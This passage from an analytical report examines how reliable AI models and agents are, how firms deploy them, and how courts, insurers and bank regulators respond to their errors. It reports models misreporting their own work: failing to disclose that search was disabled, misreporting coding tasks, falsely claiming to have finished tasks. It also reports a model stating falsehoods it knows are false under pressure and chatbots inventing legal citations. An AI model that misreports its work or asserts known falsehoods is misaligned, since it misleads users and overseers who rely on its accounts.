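Error rates are much lower in ordinary use, because people ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets far more often than about Paul Redding. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and found incorrect claims about 1.1% of the time for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%. Both rates rose with GPT-5.1 before falling with GPT-5.2, so a newer version isn't necessarily more truthful.

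OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates overstate how often errors occur in normal use, because the test uses conversations that had already gone wrong. This selection may also slightly overstate the improvement, since any new model gets a fresh attempt at questions that older models are known to have failed.

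A model can also misreport its own work. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search, but disabled the search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. These are large improvements, but they are ratios from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't show buyers how often either model misreports ordinary work.

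Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 are more mixed. It misrepresented the contents of files and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. It abstained on factual questions less than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It also did worse on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When told to, it would write that the moon landing was faked even though its reasoning identified the claim as false, and more knowledge can't fix that kind of error.

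### Reliability in agents

Agents have more ways to fail than chatbots. Rabanser and colleagues released a study of agent reliability in February 2026. The version for that summer's ICML conference corrects an error in their consistency calculation and covers 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks that contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and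 safety. Their overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because a rare disaster might barely change an average.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The parts moved very differently:

- Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
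- Agents coped well with failing tools, but many still stumbled over reworded instructions.
- They often failed a task that they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.

The poor result for consistency may come partly from how it is measured. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 70%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0.16, because it used to fail on most attempts. A buyer would still prefer the newer agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem, but some smaller models may vary less simply because they fail the same tasks every time. Consistency must eventually rise as success rates approach 100%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores at least 0.96.

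A less familiar result, about what Rabanser and colleagues call *discrimination*, is probably more important for buyers. Discrimination means that an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, which helps buyers decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help with that decision. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and it got worse for some of the newest models.

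### Which gains would have come anyway?

Developers usually change a model's size, data and training together, and they seldom publish comparisons that vary only one. So outsiders have to infer causes from pairs of models that happen to differ in a useful way.

Scale clearly adds knowledge, which by itself removes some errors. If GPT-5.5 had matched Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and kept guessing as often when it didn't know the answer, it would have answered about 28% of questions wrong instead of 37%. Halving its hallucination rate with no extra knowledge would have cut the 37% to about 18%. Scale may also help with honesty, since Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration generally improves with size. But size is neither necessary nor sufficient for abstention. GPT-5.5 almost never abstained, while Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 1% for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

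Reasoning training fixes mistakes that a model can catch by working through the problem, such as miscounted letters. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Reasoning doesn't stop a model from inventing facts about people, as o3 and o4-mini did. OpenAI reports that Astra's factual gains over Sol were largest at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't fully explain them.

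Search tools let a model look up facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday. This probably makes more difference to users than any change in what models remember, and tests without search understate how well a finished product will do. Still, a search can return nothing useful, and then the model must again choose between guessing and abstaining. OpenAI's test with the missing search tool shows that an assistant may also fail to admit it couldn't search.

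Developers would have pursued scale, reasoning and search even if nobody had cared about honesty, because all three also make models better at coding, mathematics and research. There is fairly strong evidence that they increase the number of right answers, but much weaker evidence that they teach a model to decline when it has no answer.

Training aimed at honesty or calibration is the most likely reason some models abstain more. Besides the two Gemini models, *KGHaluBench* compares Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size and gave correct descriptions equally often (38.8%). Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained far more often. Neither comparison identifies the training step responsible, but both make knowledge or size an unlikely explanation.

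Developers' accounts suggest the same. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty as a core training objective. On a multilingual test of facts, that model answered "unsure" 55% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the release was more honest across the board but less resistant to prompt injection. He suspected that Anthropic had dropped some security training because that training made the model less honest. If he is right, some of the dedicated work is undoing damage from other training.

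Dedicated work probably accounts for most of the recent gain in abstention, and general progress for most of the gain in knowledge. The dedicated work need not be difficult, since a developer that wants fewer guesses can penalize wrong answers more heavily in its own training, without any new discovery. It is harder to make a model abstain on the right questions. A heavier penalty makes a model more cautious, but if the model is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, it will withhold good answers along with bad ones.

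## Where has AI been deployed at scale, and how do firms cope with its errors?

Companies in finance, healthcare and software already run AI agents, even though the people who build these agents regard reliability as their biggest problem. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and 86 survey responses about agents in use or in pilots. In the survey, 38% of practitioners named core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes robustness and scalability as well as reliability, so the survey doesn't isolate reliability, but the interviews also suggest that it is the biggest problem.

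The teams deploy their agents anyway, mostly by limiting the damage that a mistake can do:

- Some agents can read but not change anything. One investigates outages and writes a bug report, and an engineer decides what to do about it.
- Agents that change code or settings often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the real system. Their changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the real one.
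- Many agents serve only the firm's own staff, who can spot an odd answer more easily than a customer can. Employees are the main users of 52% of the systems.
- People approve important actions. In 68% of the systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

Short runs help because errors compound. At 99% reliability per step, an agent still completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time.

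Some teams also limit how much their experts review by having a second AI model score each answer. The experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. This works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

Firms often loosen these limits gradually. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners, using AI models to extract themes and people to review them. Hallucinations, errors and delays had damaged users' confidence, so teams increasingly started with simple tasks and gave agents more autonomy in stages.

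Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached users, at firms willing to talk about them. If a bank abandoned a project because its agent made too many mistakes, that project would not appear in their results. The study is therefore good evidence about how firms overcome unreliability, but it can't show how often they fail to.

### Does AI spread first where errors are cheap to detect?

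In software development, a programmer can compile AI-written code and run tests on it within minutes, which Pan and colleagues describe as a rare advantage. By contrast, an agent that handles insurance approvals may get no feedback on a mistake until a patient's treatment is delayed or the insurer loses money.

But software has other advantages too. There is a great deal of code to train models on, and the people who build AI tools are programmers themselves, so coding might have led AI adoption even if its errors had been harder to find.

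Finance accounts for 44% of the deployed agents in Pan's survey, close behind technology at 48% (one agent can belong to several fields), even though financial errors can be expensive and slow to surface. The workarounds help to explain this. Read-only access makes an agent's errors much less harmful, though no easier to detect. A bank can use an agent to draft a report on a suspicious payment long before it would let the agent block one. So AI seems to spread first to tasks where firms can either catch errors easily or limit their harm, and most industries have some tasks of this kind.

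### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests* each engineer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests the average active developer opened each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

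The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers do not appear to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence on how much of the doubling it caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. These methods may understate an effect that grows with practice.

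The extra code did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, while the share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

However, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%.

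The quality figures may have held steady because the human reviews that disappeared had been catching few serious errors, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. It is also possible that defects are building up in code that nobody has read closely and will cause trouble later. He and colleagues can't rule this out, since their measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

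Other projects also merge a lot of AI-written code with little sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including many AI developers. Humans were least likely to review pull requests from contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, and the share they reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. Among projects active throughout, the share fell only to 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects the data covered. AI-written pull requests got less review than others overall, but this difference disappeared when the study weighted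 results by contributor.

### Is review the next limit?

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, the amount of finished software should grow much less than the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier.

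The table shows how much each kind of tool raised activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer. A *commit* is a saved bundle of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
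| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Using all three kinds of tool, including autonomous agents, raised commits by 180%. The combined gain in releases was only 30%, but that figure excludes the agents, which can't release software themselves. The fairer comparison is with the 140% gain in commits from the other two kinds of tool, which is still much larger than the gain in releases.

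Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A restaurant kitchen works similarly. If a machine chops vegetables three times as fast, the restaurant serves only slightly more meals, because the cooks still have to cook them. In the standard form of such a model, with human effort unchanged and the parameters that Demirer and colleagues estimated, a stage whose input grows to g times its old level produces

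(0.75g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old output. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. The formula then predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating the calculation for the four later stages gives a 9% rise in releases, compared with the measured 10%.

If g were infinite, the first term would vanish and releases would still rise by only 9.5%. On this model, even unlimited free code would barely help unless the later stages also sped up. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and fitted it only to the results for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts, probably because they also take over some of the later work.

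The pattern is good evidence of human bottlenecks, but code review is only one of them. People also decide what to build, test it with users and persuade someone to install it. More reliable code would shorten reviews but wouldn't help a team that lacks good ideas.

App store data suggest that these other limits are important. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Developers had already published these apps, so slow code review can't explain why so few people used them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or users never found them.

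The way Demirer and colleagues measured output may also explain some of the drop between code and releases. AI tools tend to write wordy code, which inflates the count of lines but not the counts of commits or releases. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they start a busy project. To check for this, they looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That rise is too small to explain the gains from AI agents, but it is a reason to treat the exact figures with care.

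The more direct evidence about review comes from He and colleagues, who found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. As the queue grew, the company sent more changes through AI review and began approving some automatically. Human review therefore limits output only as long as a firm requires it. Catalini and colleagues predicted this kind of behaviour, although here the company itself would bear much of the cost of any hidden defects.

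### Customer-service systems that firms cut back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that retreated from AI. In early 2024, it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the news caused shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance to fall sharply. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human.

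Errors seem to have played little part in Klarna's return to hiring people. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who praised the company's chatbot for not hallucinating but found that it mostly recited help pages and then passed him to a person. A more capable model might have fixed that, but not one that was merely more truthful.

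Klarna's retreat was also smaller than the headlines implied. The new hiring scheme started with two freelancers, and Klarna told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, so the chatbot had never replaced most of them.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the system did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that in early 2026 he predicted Klarna's own staff would shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI. These are the company's own figures and forecasts, but they suggest that Klarna kept expanding its use of AI after adding a human option.

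McDonald's ended its trial of AI ordering at drive-throughs after three years. During the trial, the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Ivanova reports these mistakes but no company statement that they were the reason for stopping, so the case is weaker evidence than it looks that errors ended the trial.

Drive-through ordering shows that errors can be easy to detect and still expensive. Anyone can see that an order for 260 nuggets is wrong, but an employee then has to correct it while other cars wait. The saving on each order is also small. If a worker paid $18 an hour takes an order in 40 seconds, automating that order saves the restaurant 20 cents in wages. If each wrong order leads to one free $8 meal, a single error cancels the saving from 40 orders, so the system has to get more than 97.5% of orders right to save money,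 even if it costs nothing to run. If an employee has to listen to every order as a precaution, the restaurant saves nothing.

### Trust as a cost

A firm that doesn't trust an AI system can often use it anyway and pay for checking, which adds a cost to each task. The drive-through can't afford much checking because it saves only 20 cents per order, whereas a software company can afford quite a lot.

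At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That works out at about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs the company $100 an hour, 12 minutes of review costs about as much as the AI. A more reliable model that halved that time would save the company $10 per pull request, which it could keep or spend on more AI.

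Checking AI's work can also bring in revenue for AI developers. The company that has AI tools review 84% of pull requests is using AI both to write code and to look for mistakes in it, and some of the teams in Pan's study pay for a second model to judge the first. Most of the teams interviewed for the study chose leading commercial models and considered the running costs negligible next to the cost of the experts whose time the agents save. For these buyers, unreliability may be a reason to pay for the best model available.

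He's company was an unusually willing buyer, with no limit on its AI budget and a public target to meet. Its spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, while the share of changes that people checked fell. Any effect of distrust in holding back its AI spending was too small to see.

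## Have court rulings and insurers made firms more cautious?

A software company that stops reviewing AI-written code mostly risks its own product, but a lawyer or an airline that passes an AI system's error on to someone else may have to answer for it in court. If judges made such errors expensive, firms would have good reason to buy less AI or wait for more reliable models.

### Three cases and their costs

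In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued the airline Avianca over an injury. His lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they asked ChatGPT for precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

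The judge found bad faith, largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the first warning. American lawyers already had to answer for whatever they sign, and his ruling made clear that they can't blame the software.

In the second case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund. Rivers (2024) decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of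 the site against another.

Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, about half the price of Moffatt's two tickets. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental step in the law. The decision also rested on negligence, because Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with good test records might have a better defence, so evidence of reliability could have some legal value even when a system makes mistakes.

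The third case, which never went to court, involved a report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the country's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. In 2025, an academic at the University of Sydney noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. It also repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations were unaffected.

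The refund showed that a customer can get money back for invented sources, but it set no legal rule. Even the full fee would have been trivial for a firm that earns more than A$2 billion a year in Australia. The embarrassment did not end such errors in the consulting industry. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) described a similar failure at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals.

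### How many false citations have courts found?

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake, but he later called this naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025, and by 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026).

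The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It excludes mere allegations and misses false citations that nobody noticed. American cases are overrepresented because American court records are easier to search. Cases from before 2025 are probably undercounted because nobody was collecting them systematically then. An entry may record only a warning.

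Many of the people in Charlotin's file are not lawyers. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the file on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The cases with lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

These are small numbers for a country with so many lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, calculates that there was about one documented incident for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many incidents, all things considered.

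The worldwide count may also have peaked. It fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, though some of it could disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions.

An experiment with older models gives less reason for optimism. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have a 74% chance of including a false one. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so models may have improved during 2026. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which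 makes their work slower to check.

### The heaviest penalties

Some courts have become much harsher since *Mata*:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon imposed penalties and fees of $110,204, the largest sum that Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. The court objected that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up.
- An Illinois court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners another $10,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the firm's policy already required lawyers to review AI output meticulously.
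- In New York, a company lost its whole trademark case in February 2026 because its lawyer kept filing false citations. Fourteen of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) adds that the lawyer later had to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.
- A federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months in June 2026. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, extended the suspension to the immigration courts.
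- On 24 November 2026, Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) makes clear that she had also neglected clients, so the four invented cases were only part of the reason.

Most penalties are far smaller. Only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers had a recorded payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. By mid-2026, LawDistrict, an online provider of legal documents, had found recorded payments totaling just over $1.15 million, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

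Suppose that one American case in a hundred contains AI research that nobody checked. There would then be about 410 such cases for each documented incident, so a $3,000 fine for each one would average about $7 per case. That is less than two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Suspension is a much stronger threat because it takes away the lawyer's income.

A fixed price per error gives a clearer incentive. An Oregon appeals court charges lawyers $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* describes a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations. The charges came to $16,500, but the judges capped the fine at $10,000. If looking up a citation takes two minutes and costs $10, the $500 charge makes GPT-5.1's citations worth checking as long as the court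 would catch at least 30% of the false ones. With the best version of GPT-4o, the average charge would be about $6 per unchecked citation even if the court caught every false one, which is less than the cost of checking. As models improve, fines of this size give lawyers less reason to check.

### Who pays when an AI system is wrong?

A firm is generally liable for what it tells its customers, whether through an employee or a chatbot, as Air Canada discovered. Willison (2026) quotes an argument for applying the same principle to AI agents: if companies could escape liability by blaming an AI system, they would have an incentive to replace human staff with AI even where the AI did worse work.

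Professionals have additional duties, which don't depend on how an error arose. A lawyer owes the court honest citations, and a consultant owes the client competent work under their contract.

Product liability works differently because it falls mainly on manufacturers. The European Union's revised directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technical evidence is too hard to obtain. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and companies can't use it to recover their own losses. A company that builds an AI model into its own product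 can count as the manufacturer.

Business customers therefore depend mostly on their contracts with AI suppliers. These contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate output and cap the supplier's liability, often at the previous year's fees. If a travel agency pays $20,000 a year for a chatbot whose bad advice costs it $500,000 in refunds, it could recover at most $20,000 under such a cap. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

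Liability can thus make a careless buyer behave like a cautious one. If the shipping firm had to pay the whole cost of each customs error instead of a fifth, unchecked AI would have to be 96.2% reliable to break even, up from 81%. The supplier's liability is capped, so it would be affected only through lost sales.

### What insurers have done

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and didn't mention it, so insurers could have to pay for AI errors they hadn't factored into premiums. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI.

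Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability policies, which don't normally pay for a customer's purely financial loss. Professional liability policies are more relevant to bad advice, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for these policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. In 2025, AIG and Great American also asked regulators to allow AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

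Other insurers saw a new market. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI model before insuring it, and the policy pays if the model later performs well below the tested level. For instance, it might pay for losses after a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it would not cover the original 5% error rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has independent auditors test AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance linked to the results.

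Insurance can make AI worth using even when it prevents no errors. Suppose a chatbot saves a travel agency $60,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 million loss. The average loss is only $10,000 a year, but a single bad year would bankrupt the agency, so it may reasonably decide not to use the chatbot. An insurer that covers many such agencies could charge each one $15,000 a year to take on the risk. The agency would then keep $45,000 of its annual savings and know its costs in advance.

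Now suppose the insurer can't tell whether the yearly risk is 1% or 5%. If it assumes 5%, it has to charge at least $50,000 to cover the average loss. With the same 50% margin as before, the premium would be $75,000, and the agency would do without the chatbot. A trustworthy test showing that the risk was 1% would make the sale possible without any change to the chatbot. Research on measuring reliability could plausibly increase revenue in this way.

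AI errors are difficult to insure because they may not be independent. A hundred agencies rarely have a fire on the same day, but a faulty update to one popular model could harm them all at once. The insurer would then owe $100 million instead of the usual $1 million. It has to hold money in reserve for that possibility, which raises premiums, and some insurers prefer not to offer the coverage.

Whether insurance exclusions have led firms to use less AI is mostly unknown. The exclusions are optional and recent, and a firm that loses its cover can keep using AI and bear the risk itself.

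### Did lawyers use AI less?

Lawyers are a good test of whether rulings deter AI use, because they have faced far more rulings about AI errors than any other profession. Their use of AI kept rising. In the American Bar Association's technology surveys, the share of lawyers using it rose from 11% in 2023, the year of *Mata*, to 30% in 2024. Thomson Reuters, which asked a different question, found that the share of legal organisations using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Over the same period, cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 to 207.

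Figures for 2026 come from court filings instead of surveys. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of that year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. Many of the people filing them had no lawyer, so the figure is better evidence of AI use in court than of AI use by lawyers.

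Lawyers might have adopted AI faster without the sanctions. About three-quarters of those in the Bar Association's 2024 survey named accuracy as a concern, and some presumably held back because of it. But the largest firms, which have the most valuable reputations to protect, used AI the most. At firms with at least 100 lawyers, 46% used it, compared with 18% of lawyers practising alone. Big firms can more easily afford specialised products and junior staff to check the results, which suggests the cost of using AI safely held lawyers back more than fear of the courts did.

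The rulings had a clearer effect on how lawyers are supposed to use AI. By 2026, American judges had issued more than 100 orders on AI use, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), its state bar has also proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed a similar rule. Few of the best-known rulings ban AI outright. The New York judge who ended the trademark case said that she did not oppose using AI for legal research.

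Sanctions also give lawyers a reason to pay for specialised research tools that search real cases. These tools are probably more reliable than general-purpose models, but they still make things up. *Commit or Abstain?* cites one study in which they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Both studies tested older products, but Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 cases in Charlotin's file that named a product sold to lawyers.

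AI can help with the checking too. Liu and colleagues built an agent that looks up citations in legal databases, and with GPT-5 it caught 84% of the errors they had planted in real briefs. Judging by their reported scores, though, only about two in five of its warnings were correct, so somebody still has to review them.

Spending two minutes on each citation in a brief with 60 citations takes two hours, or $600 at $300 an hour, and reading the cases takes much longer. A more reliable model wouldn't necessarily remove this cost. The shipping firm could drop its check once its system was reliable enough, but American courts expect lawyers to read the cases they cite, however good the software is. The American Bar Association allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, which leaves some room for savings on work that never reaches a court. For court filings, reliability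 research will save lawyers less money than it would save a business that is free to stop checking.

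## Do validation rules in banking, insurance and healthcare slow AI down?

Unlike courts, which punish an AI error after it has done harm, regulators of banks and medical devices often want evidence that a system works before anyone relies on it. Their rules can therefore delay even a system that makes few mistakes.

### How a bank validates a model

American banks have had a procedure for this since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. The agencies had statistical models in mind, such as a formula that estimates how likely car buyers are to default on their loans. A bank that built such a formula would take five steps under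 SR 11-7:

1. It adds the formula to an inventory of its models, with a note of what each one is for.
2. The developers document the data, the assumptions and the known weaknesses, in enough detail for a stranger to understand how the formula works.
3. People who didn't build the formula validate it. They question its logic, test it on fresh data and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.
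4. The bank monitors the formula after launch, since a recession or a new type of customer could make it less accurate.
5. The bank limits its use. If the formula works badly for self-employed people, a loan officer might have to decide those cases.

The third step is fairly easy when a model produces a number. If the formula predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance alone will rarely push the count above 350, so 400 defaults would show that something is wrong.

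The agencies called SR 11-7 guidance, but banks had reason to treat it as binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, according to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article also argues that applying it rigidly to large language models was slowing thoughtful deployment.

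### Why language models fit the procedure badly

When a language model summarises loan applications, the bank has no prediction to check a year later, so validators have to read the summaries and decide what counts as an error. Two validators may disagree about whether leaving out one late payment is serious. The model may also summarise the same application differently the next day.

Testing therefore takes a lot of expert time. By the rule used earlier for self-driving cars, a bank needs about 300 summaries in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each one and costs $100 an hour, the test costs $10,000.

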